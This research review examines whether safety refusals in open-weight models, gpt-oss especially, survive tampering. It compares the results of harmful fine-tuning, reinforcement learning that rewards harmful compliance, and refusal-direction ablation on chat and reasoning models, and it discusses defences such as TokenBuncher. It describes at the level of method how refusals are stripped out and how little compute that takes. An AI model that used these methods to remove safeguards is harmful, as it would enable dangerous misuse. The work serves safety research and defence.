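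Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning, and recommend considering absolute risk so that a series of small steps doesn't bring open models to a dangerous level. OpenAI's answer thus depends on the High threshold, which is supposed to stop the process however small each step is. Outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to that threshold, because OpenAI published expert baselines for individual tests but not which of them a model must exceed to count as High. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations but still saw about a 25% chance that, in hindsight, gpt-oss would look like a High-capability model.

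### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, although METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations the three reviewers made in total.

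In response to the review, OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' abilities, and tested all the models again. It also added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. The test was especially important to whether a model would count as High because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests in use at the time. One reviewer suggested removing ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided a signal the other tests didn't.

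METR also asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. METR counts this request as met because OpenAI published separate results for the version with only anti-refusal training. Those results help explain the capability scores, but they don't include the intermediate measurements that would show how quickly the refusals disappeared.

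METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High rating and considers this request only partially addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

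METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its public account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says this didn't change its conclusions. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to how an early draft of the paper differed from the published version, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The removed passage was about the thresholds, the issue METR was least satisfied with.

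The scope was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and the early results it shared came from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. METR assessed the method, not whether OpenAI should release the model. It also pointed out that the threat model left out some plausible routes to harm. For example, a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then develop further.

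### Later models have dated the conclusion about risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025. By then, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable system in biology, since the company had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High a few weeks before gpt-oss's release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, open models would have matched o3 and ChatGPT agent well before the end of 2026.

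A small comparison from September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), is consistent with this. A molecular biologist graded reports by several models on one harmless research question. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each received 85% at their highest effort setting, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 received 75%. One question and one judge can't establish a ranking, but comparing a new open-weight model with o3 would clearly no longer be enough. Closed models have improved too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a version of OpenAI's latest model with its biological safeguards removed was highly capable across the benchmarks.

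These developments reduce the marginal risk of gpt-oss itself, because an attacker now has stronger open models to choose from. They also mean that its test results can't establish that a new model is safe. OpenAI reused the results once, for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that these models were fine-tuned from gpt-oss without additional biology or cybersecurity data. Reusing results is reasonable for such closely related models, but a more capable model needs its own test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to treat worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release.

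The finding about refusals still holds, because it doesn't depend on how gpt-oss compares with other models. OpenAI can't update the copies people have already downloaded, so a method that removed their refusals in 2025 will still work on them. The finding may also matter more as models improve. The safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured in chat models widened with size, and it would probably also widen as reasoning models become more capable.

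Outsiders removed gpt-oss's refusals without OpenAI's software or a seven-figure budget. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after the release, made by editing the model's internals. OpenAI's study doesn't compare gpt-oss with chat models, but other researchers fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and their measurements allow that comparison.

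## Do reasoning models resist better than chat models under the same test?

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers applied the same harmful fine-tuning to seven chat models and eight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 11% to 86% for the chat models and from 32% to 84% for the reasoning models. The reasoning models started out less safe and ended up about as unsafe as the chat models, so they showed no clear extra resistance. TamperBench, a broader benchmark from the same year, also found small differences, and their direction varied by model family.

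### Microsoft's test of 15 models

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with RL that rewards compliance with harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues had also used RL to remove gpt-oss's refusals, but they published no chat model for comparison. The Microsoft team fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on a set of harmful requests and one on a single request. They adjusted the training settings for each model family, which makes it less likely that the settings suited one family better than another.

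The table pairs each chat model with the most similar reasoning model in the study. Each figure is an average over five benchmarks of harmful requests, calculated from the published results. Four benchmarks count harmful answers, and the fifth, StrongREJECT, gives an average score. After each arrow, the first figure is for training on the set of requests and the second is for training on the single request.

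| Chat model | Reasoning model | Same base model? | Chat model, before → after (%) | Reasoning model, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Yes | 12 → 92 / 86 | 25 → 78 / 79 |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | Yes | 11 → 90 / 88 | 41 → 90 / 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 11 → 85 / 90 | 55 → 84 / 82 |
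| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 8 → 82 / 86 | 40 → 86 / 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Related | 12 → 81 / 78 | 59 → 80 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | No | 12 → 81 / 78 | 19 → 87 / 79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B | No | 8 → 82 / 86 | 18 → 86 / 90 |

After training on the set of requests, the reasoning model ended lower than the chat model in four pairs (in one by only 0.2 points) and higher in three. After training on the single request, it ended lower in three pairs and higher in four. On average across the seven pairs, the reasoning models ended 0.7 points lower after training on the set and 1.2 points lower after training on the single request.

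Most of these pairs provide little evidence about RL, because the three R1 models are distilled, and so are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Mistral's Ministral pairs are closer to a controlled comparison, since each pair shares a base model and a developer, but Russinovich and colleagues don't say how much RL the Reasoning versions had.

### Is the gap in the smaller Ministral pair real?

Only one pair shows a large difference in favor of the reasoning model. After training on the set of requests, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning ended 14 points below the Instruct version. Much of the gap comes from AdvBench, where the Reasoning version reached 74% and the Instruct version 97%.

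The choice of test requests adds an error of about 2 points either way to each average, which is too small to explain the gap on its own. But the result also depends heavily on the fine-tuning. When the team trained the same Reasoning model on the single request, its AdvBench result was 88% instead of 74%, and the gap with the Instruct version on that benchmark shrank from 23 points to 4. Across all 15 models, the five-benchmark average differed by 3.8 points between the two versions of the training, and by as much as 8.2 points for Google's Gemma 3. Russinovich and colleagues report no repeat runs, so these differences are the best available guide to how much a result might change if the experiment were repeated. They are an imperfect guide because they mix chance with the effect of changing the data.

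The larger Ministral pair is evidence against a general advantage for reasoning models. Both 14-billion-parameter models ended at 90% after training on the set of requests. If reasoning training generally made refusals harder to remove, the two results should have differed.

The tests also may not have suited the Reasoning models. Before any tampering, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solved 35% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, while the Instruct version solved 85%. A model trained to reason should not do so much worse. The test may have cut off its long responses or failed to find the final answer in them. If something similar happened with the harmful requests, the grader would have missed some harmful answers and made the model look safer than it was.

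At 14 billion parameters, the Reasoning version's average rose less, by 49 points compared with 79, but only because it started out less safe.

### gpt-oss-20b lost its refusals too

gpt-oss-20b is the most relevant model in the study, because OpenAI trained it with both heavy RL and deliberative alignment. It was also one of the two safest models before fine-tuning, with an average of 3% across the five benchmarks.

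On Sorry-Bench, a set of 450 requests sorted into narrow categories, its ASR rose from 13% to 93% after training on a single request. Most of the original 13% came from fairly mild categories, such as medical and legal advice, religion and ethics. The original model answered no requests about malware, terrorism or violent crime, while the fine-tuned model answered at least 60% of requests in every category. On AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, ASR was at or near 0% for the original model and between 77% and 96% for the two fine-tuned versions.

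gpt-oss-20b scored much lower on StrongREJECT, at 46% after training on the single request, the lowest of the 15 models. This may not be a sign of resistance, because the score also reflects how good the answers are. If gpt-oss-20b complied as often here as on Sorry-Bench, its compliant answers averaged about half marks, and the low score would come from mediocre answers rather than refusals. After training on the set of requests, it scored 61%, higher than three of the other models, so the weak answers seem to depend on the training data as well as on the model.

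Google's Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, is a useful comparison because it was just as likely to refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning, though the two models differ in size, developer and pretraining.

| Model | Before | After training on the set | After training on one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 3% | 80% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat) | 3% | 86% | 80% |

gpt-oss-20b looks slightly more robust after one version of the training and slightly less robust after the other. A difference that changes direction like this is no evidence of an advantage from heavy RL.

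### A test that was too easy to separate the models

All 15 models ended between 76% and 92%, so differences between them would be hard to see. The amount of training also varied, because the team stopped each run early based on its reward. The paper gives typical ranges for training length, but not how long each model needed.

Russinovich and colleagues also repeatedly halved the set of training requests for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the chat model Gemma 3 12B, until only one request was left. The fine-tuning still worked on all three, so the experiment shows how little data an attacker needs but doesn't help rank the models by resistance.

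The study's measure of success also depends on how well the models kept their general ability. Russinovich and colleagues multiply ASR by the share of ability that remains:

$$\text{overall score} = \text{ASR} \times \frac{\text{ability after}}{\text{ability before}}$$

The Microsoft team averages the second factor over six ability tests. For gpt-oss-20b after training on the single request, the average is about 1.02, which would suggest the model became slightly more capable. But individual scores changed a lot in both directions. The score for following precise instructions fell from 69% to 56%, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, rose from 50% to 55%. Learning to comply with one harmful request is unlikely to have taught the model any academic facts. gpt-oss-20b also scored above 80% on MMLU in OpenAI's own tests, so the 50% probably reflects how the Microsoft team ran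 the test. A change in the format of the model's answers could explain the apparent gain.

The average hides a more important loss in the Ministral Reasoning models' GSM8K scores. These fell by about a third after training on the set of requests, from 55% to 36% at 14 billion parameters and from 35% to 24% at 8 billion. The Instruct versions lost only 6% and 13% of their original scores, and the R1 distilled models kept almost all of theirs. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore reduce some reasoning models' ability more than chat models', even when it removes refusals equally well. That would make those reasoning models less useful to an attacker, but the low starting scores make this hard to judge.

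### TamperBench found opposite patterns in Qwen and Llama

A single attack may happen to suit some models better than others. Hossain and colleagues reduced this problem in TamperBench by testing 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, two were fine-tuning on harmless text, and one manipulated the model's internal representation of a prompt without retraining the model. For each fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings on every model. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

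Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had modified to resist attacks, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. Among the unmodified models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each model's highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Their averages over the malicious attacks were even closer together, between 0.82 and 0.85.

The limit on lost ability made a large difference. Without it, the most harmful result for Qwen3-8B came from a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness especially sharply for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so part of their apparent resistance came from the limit.

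TamperBench compares post-trained models with their base models, but doesn't pair chat models with reasoning models. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models generally ended up less harmful than their base models. At 4 billion parameters, harmfulness across the malicious attacks averaged 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models ended up more harmful than their base models, particularly at 1 billion parameters.

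The StrongREJECT formula helps separate lost refusals from better answers. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of requests, and the base model refused 9%. Their answers also differed slightly in how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) they were. Putting the published averages into the formula gives

$$\text{post-trained: } 0.85 \times \frac{4.60 + 4.51 - 2}{8} \approx 0.76 \qquad \text{base: } 0.91 \times \frac{4.76 + 4.65 - 2}{8} \approx 0.84$$

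If the post-trained model had refused only 9% of requests, it would have scored about 0.81. Refusals therefore explain a little over half of the gap, and weaker answers explain the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates were almost the same (11% and 10%), and most of the remaining difference came from answer quality.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B both had a refusal rate of 10%. The instruction-tuned version had a higher harmfulness score because it was better at answering questions, including harmful ones. A base model often continues the text of a request instead of replying to it. Post-training can therefore raise a tampered model's harmfulness score without making its refusals easier to remove.

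These differences are probably not due to chance, because they are in the same direction at several model sizes in each family and under two graders. But they are small compared with the effect of changing the grader. A second automatic grader gave the tampered Qwen3-4B an average of 0.62 instead of 0.76. Hossain and colleagues also read ten responses from the untampered Qwen3-4B and found five refusals and five incoherent answers, which suggests that the test didn't suit that model well.

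The Qwen3 models' advantage of 1 to 6 percentage points in refusals is far smaller than the 28-point advantage of a Llama 3 model protected with a defence called TAR. After tampering, the protected model refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the unprotected version. However, even before tampering, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with roughly 45% for the unprotected version.

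### Two larger models

All the Qwen3 models in the main comparison are distilled. Hossain and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba did train with several stages of RL. They compared it with the chat model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, fine-tuning each model with LoRA on 64 harmful examples under 30 combinations of settings.

Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives under harmful LoRA. Under jailbreak-tuning, which the team tried only on the Qwen models at this scale, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.89. Qwen3-32B, which had its own RL training, was thus about as easy to change as the distilled Qwen3-8B.

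The gap of 0.07 between Qwen3-32B and the Llama model could reflect a small benefit from RL, but it could equally reflect the Llama model's greater size, a difference in how the two write, or chance. Hossain and colleagues don't report how many of the larger models' responses were refusals, so resistance can't be separated from answer quality as it can for the smaller models.

### Why the kind of fine-tuning matters

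TamperBench relied on supervised fine-tuning, while the Microsoft team used RL. This choice can affect a comparison between chat models and reasoning models, because the two kinds of training don't damage reasoning equally. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in three chat models, using similar amounts of computing time for each kind of training. During RL, a separate model rewarded harmful answers.

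The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team tried three strengths of supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy on WMDP questions about dangerous knowledge, which the team rewrote to make the user's bad intentions explicit. To score well, a model must both comply and know the answer.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT requests | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | Dangerous knowledge |
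|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, weakest | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, medium | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 11.8% |
| RL | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 65.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning either left most refusals intact or badly damaged the model's math ability, while RL removed more refusals without clear damage. After the strongest supervised fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to most StrongREJECT requests but answered only 12% of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly, fewer than before. The same pattern appeared with LoRA, where GSM8K accuracy was 88% after RL but 50% or 35% after supervised fine-tuning.

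RL probably does less damage because the model learns from text it wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards someone else's style, and if the example answers contain no careful reasoning, the model may stop reasoning carefully on other tasks too. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do much damage. Perplexity included chains of thought in its training answers for R1 1776, which mostly kept R1's reasoning scores. Even in Feng and colleagues' study, the weakest supervised fine-tuning brought another chat model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, to 69% on StrongREJECT requests without lowering its GSM8K score. The Ministral Reasoning models lost a third of their GSM8K scores, which suggests that RL isn't always harmless either.

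This can make a damaged reasoning model look resistant, because a broken chain of thought can lower the quality of its harmful answers, while a chat model has no trained chain of thought to lose. Manual review of every output avoided part of this problem in the Bristol comparison of a distilled R1 model with Mistral-7B, but most studies depend on automatic graders.

The attacks took little compute in both cases. Fine-tuning a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters took between 1 and 2 GPU-hours, and fewer than 100 steps of RL got past most of the built-in safety training. Feng and colleagues compare this with the 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours that other developers spent on instruction-tuning models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Someone who wants a harmful model therefore needs much less compute if they start from a developer's finished one.

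### The same RL on a distilled reasoning model

Feng and colleagues also tried harmful RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rewarding only its final answers, not its chain of thought. On HarmBench, its share of harmful answers rose from 25% to 46%. For the chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share had risen from 8% to 45%. On StrongREJECT requests, the share rose from 37% to 70% for the distilled model and from 6% to 79% for the chat model.

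The 9-point difference on StrongREJECT is slightly larger than sampling 313 requests would normally produce by chance. But the chat model's result ranged from 70% to 80% across four RL algorithms, and the team tested the distilled model against only one of them. The distilled model's 70% is therefore within the range that a chat model can produce under a slightly different attack. The difference on HarmBench was negligible. The team doesn't report the distilled model's mathematics scores after the attack, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the model kept its reasoning ability.

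### RL can protect refusals when that is its purpose

The same study mainly aimed to develop a defence, TokenBuncher, and its success shows that a short period of RL can make refusals much harder to remove with more RL. TokenBuncher exploits the fact that RL depends on differences between a model's answers, as in DeepSeek's GRPO formula. If a model gives practically the same refusal every time, all the answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

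Feng and colleagues express this through entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

A model that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero. Under assumptions that include limited rewards and a model still close to its starting point, they prove that the size of each RL update has an upper limit:

$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

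Here $\nabla J$ is the gradient RL uses to update the parameters, $\bar H$ is the model's average entropy, and $C$ is a constant. As entropy on harmful requests approaches zero, so does the gradient.

The defence uses RL to reward predictable responses to harmful requests, while keeping behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. It also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If an attacker makes those tokens more likely, the noise grows and the model's answers become incoherent. With 200 steps of this training, the three chat models gave harmful answers to less than 2% of requests after each of the four RL attacks. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to about 12% of requests on both benchmarks, compared with 46% and 70% without the defence.

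This is far less RL than the 10,400 steps DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The reward evidently mattered much more than the length of training. The protection is narrow, though. It works by removing the variation RL needs, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't need that variation because the attacker supplies the answers. To defend against attackers who begin with supervised fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues combined TokenBuncher with another defence. Harmful answers also rose to about 14% when the attack used requests unlike those in the defence's training data.

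The entropy argument suggests one way ordinary reasoning training might help. Feng and colleagues trained a chat model with RL on GSM8K for 1,000 steps and found that its entropy on mathematics problems fell steadily. If heavy RL made refusals equally predictable, they might become harder to remove with more RL. But the measurement covered only mathematics, and the Microsoft team changed gpt-oss-20b easily, which suggests that any such effect is small.

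### What is known about the largest models of 2026

The comparisons above stop at 70 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi series, are far bigger and cost much more to retrain, so these results may not carry over to them. Public evaluations often test these larger models only as released, which measures their safety and capability but not how well their safety training survives fine-tuning.

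The US standards agency NIST and its British partners evaluated Kimi K3 on skills such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. They switched off the external safeguards of the American closed models so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' abilities. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at such attacks. The evaluators described the results as preliminary.

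A forum post, *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model*, describes a different kind of tampering with the earlier Kimi K2.5. Its author added fixed vectors to the model's internal activations without retraining it. This reduced the share of English answers biased towards the Chinese Communist Party from about half to 7%, but had much less effect on refusals of harmful requests. The author suggests that the political bias was added to the model separately, whereas refusals come from many parts of its training. The post withholds most details of the attack on refusals, and a stronger version might have worked better. Still, the weaker effect on refusals fits a finding in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that removing refusal directions works less reliably on reasoning models than on chat models, although neither result concerns fine-tuning.

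## Is refusal stored differently in models that reason before answering?

In many chat models, a single direction in the internal activations controls refusal. In reasoning models, refusal also seems to depend partly on the chain of thought, so edits aimed at one direction tend to work less well. However, the evidence on gpt-oss-20b conflicts, and how hard a model is to edit this way is a poor predictor of how it will respond to harmful fine-tuning.

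### One direction in chat models

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Such a list is like a point in a space with one dimension per number, and some directions in that space correspond to concepts or behaviors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusal. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

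$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the model's activations on instruction $t$, $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, and $B$ is the set of harmless ones. For example, if activations had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) on harmful instructions and (1, 2) on harmless ones, $r$ would be (4, 0), and only the first number would distinguish the two sets.

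The team then removed the part of the activations that lay along $r$ in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals of harmful requests dropped sharply, while other abilities changed little. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga.

The edit worked better on some chat models than on others. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 79% for the edited Qwen 7B but only 23% for the edited Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt. Without that prompt, Llama's rate was 80%. A chat model can therefore appear resistant to this edit because of something other than reasoning, such as its system prompt.

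Direct edits and fine-tuning are different tests of how deeply a model has learned to refuse. To remove refusal with a direct edit, someone has to work out where the model stores it. Fine-tuning doesn't require this, because the training process finds whatever changes make the model comply. A model that spreads refusal across many places might therefore resist a simple edit and still lose its refusals to fine-tuning.

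### The same edit on four reasoning models

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* applied this approach to three distilled models and gpt-oss-20b. The team calculated two directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The table shows what share of 487 harmful or borderline requests each model refused. The team had not used these requests to find the directions.

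| Model | Before the edit | Prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These drops look as large as those in chat models, but they overstate how completely the refusals disappeared. The team generated up to 25 responses per request and apparently counted a request as refused only if its average StrongREJECT score was below 0.4. A request that a model refused half the time and answered fully the other half would average 0.5 and not count as refused.

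Another test used 24 requests that all four models had refused before the edit. With the chain-of-thought direction removed, R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 0.89 on these requests, but gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.52 and Qwen3-8B 0.50. These two models must still have refused often or given weak answers.

The edit also did more damage than in chat models, typically lowering scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original values. According to the paper, a single direction doesn't separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in reasoning models as in chat models. The two directions in each model had little in common, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal. However, the contrast with chat models relies on earlier results from Arditi and colleagues, who used different models and requests.

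### Does incoherent text explain the conflict over gpt-oss?

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) reported that no single direction coherently removed refusal from gpt-oss-20b. Removing a direction calculated at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing one calculated at the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Removing a third, averaged over the whole chain of thought, stopped the model refusing in 88% of cases, but only by making its text incoherent.

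Incoherence also affected the earlier study. When that team removed gpt-oss-20b's prompt direction, 39.9% of the model's attempts on the 24 requests never finished, compared with 2.4% before the edit. Some fell into endless loops or turned into gibberish. The team scored unfinished attempts as zero, but the finished ones averaged about 0.94, so the overall average was 0.56, above the threshold for refusal. The low refusal rate of 7.0% therefore doesn't show how badly the edit damaged the model.

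Damage doesn't explain the whole conflict, though. About 60% of attempts finished after that edit and scored highly, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found coherent answers only 4% of the time. The discrepancy is even larger for the chain-of-thought direction, which left only 4.1% of attempts unfinished in the earlier study. Some finished answers may have been nonsense that the grader missed, since it was instructed to lean towards higher scores. But a model that wrote mostly gibberish should have lost nearly all its reasoning ability, and the same edit typically removed only 5% to 30% of it.

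The two studies probably also differ in how they chose and applied their directions. The earlier team tried several versions on some of its test requests and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while leaving most answers complete, which favored a successful result.

Reblitz-Richardson's results for the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct show that the effect of removing the refusal direction can depend a lot on the method used. One method reduced refusals from 57.5% to zero. Another changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but in 33 of those cases the model switched from complying to refusing.

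Other simple edits may still work on gpt-oss-20b, even though three directions failed. People have published hundreds of edited gpt-oss versions, which suggests that simple edits can work, although some of those versions may have changed more than one direction.

Even if gpt-oss-20b is unusually hard to edit, RL may not be the reason. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) suggests this design may explain why a related experiment only partly worked. Adding a direction associated with a new defence made gpt-oss-20b refuse 53% of test prompts, but the opposite edit, meant to undo the defence, didn't produce convincing results.

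Reasoning models aren't the only models that still refuse some requests after a direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson's edit eliminated refusals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with no trained chain of thought.

### The chain of thought as a second carrier of refusal

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the activations from those of the chain of thought. For 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused, they pushed the model's activations towards compliance along its refusal direction, while controlling which chain of thought it had when it answered.

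| Activations pushed towards compliance? | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| No | The rewritten one, reused | 48% |

With the original chain of thought held fixed, the push reversed only 39% of refusals, and a direction calculated at the end of the chain of thought reversed a similar 43%. Removing the chain of thought raised the figure to 70%, so the original reasoning must have been helping the model refuse. That reasoning still contained the case for refusing, and the model could read it while writing its answer.

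When the model wrote a new chain of thought while its activations were being pushed, the figure rose to 94%. The push now affected the reasoning as well as the answer, and the new reasoning favored compliance. When the team stopped pushing the activations but kept the new chain of thought, the model answered 48% of the requests, so the text alone reversed about half of the refusals.

The two effects seem to reinforce each other. If the push had a 39% chance of reversing a refusal and the new chain of thought had an independent 48% chance, together they would reverse $1 - 0.61 \times 0.52$, or about 68%, of refusals. They actually reversed 94%. Part of the difference arises because the 39% comes from a test in which the original reasoning worked against the push.

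This is good evidence that refusal depends on the chain of thought in this model, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B was distilled and had no RL training itself. Li, Si and colleagues found the same model much less safe than Yang and colleagues did, though both used JailbreakBench, so the baseline also depends on the test conditions. Yang and colleagues' automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses. At that accuracy, the difference between 39% and 43% is not meaningful, but the jump from 39% to 94% is far too large to be a labeling error.

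Some evidence suggests the same effect in gpt-oss-20b. Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a request was either harmful or acceptable. With an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests tested. With an argument that the request was acceptable, it answered six of ten harmful requests it had previously refused, and five of the ten in a repeat of the experiment. The samples are small, but they show that reasoning can change whether a model trained with heavy RL refuses a request.

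### How early does the model decide?

A chain of thought can affect refusal without containing careful reasoning about whether to help. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examined requests for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on the same examples.

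In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The paper suggests that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. If so, results from distilled models may not apply well to models trained with RL. The models also differ in size and safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found less deliberation in several families of reasoning models, including gpt-oss, Qwen, Olmo and Phi. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its activations from before it had written any visible reasoning. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of about 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The outcome rarely changed after about the first 20% of the reasoning. About 74% of the passages that looked like deliberation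 came after the model had settled on refusing or complying.

These findings are compatible with the chain of thought influencing the decision. Most requests may be clear enough for the prompt to determine the outcome, while the reasoning matters for the rest. The earlier study selected requests with varying outcomes, so it would be expected to find more gradual decisions. A predictable decision can also depend on the chain of thought if the prompt reliably leads the model to write reasoning that supports it. This may have been true of the original chains of thought in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

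*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that the internal refusal signal drops sharply at the end of the reasoning only in reasoning models with poor safety. In safer ones, such as Phi and the reasoning versions of Qwen3, the signal stayed about level or rose. A model's safety training therefore seems to affect whether its reasoning preserves refusal, so a chain of thought doesn't protect refusals by itself.

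### Are newer models harder to edit?

If larger post-training budgets made refusal harder to locate and remove, newer models should resist edits better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) compared older and newer models in five pairs. Young edited each model with several direction-based methods and a more flexible one that doesn't depend on a refusal direction, using the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much each edit could disturb the first token of harmless answers.

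The table shows how many percentage points more the newer model refused, out of 972 harmful requests.

| Older model → newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the more flexible edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
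| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

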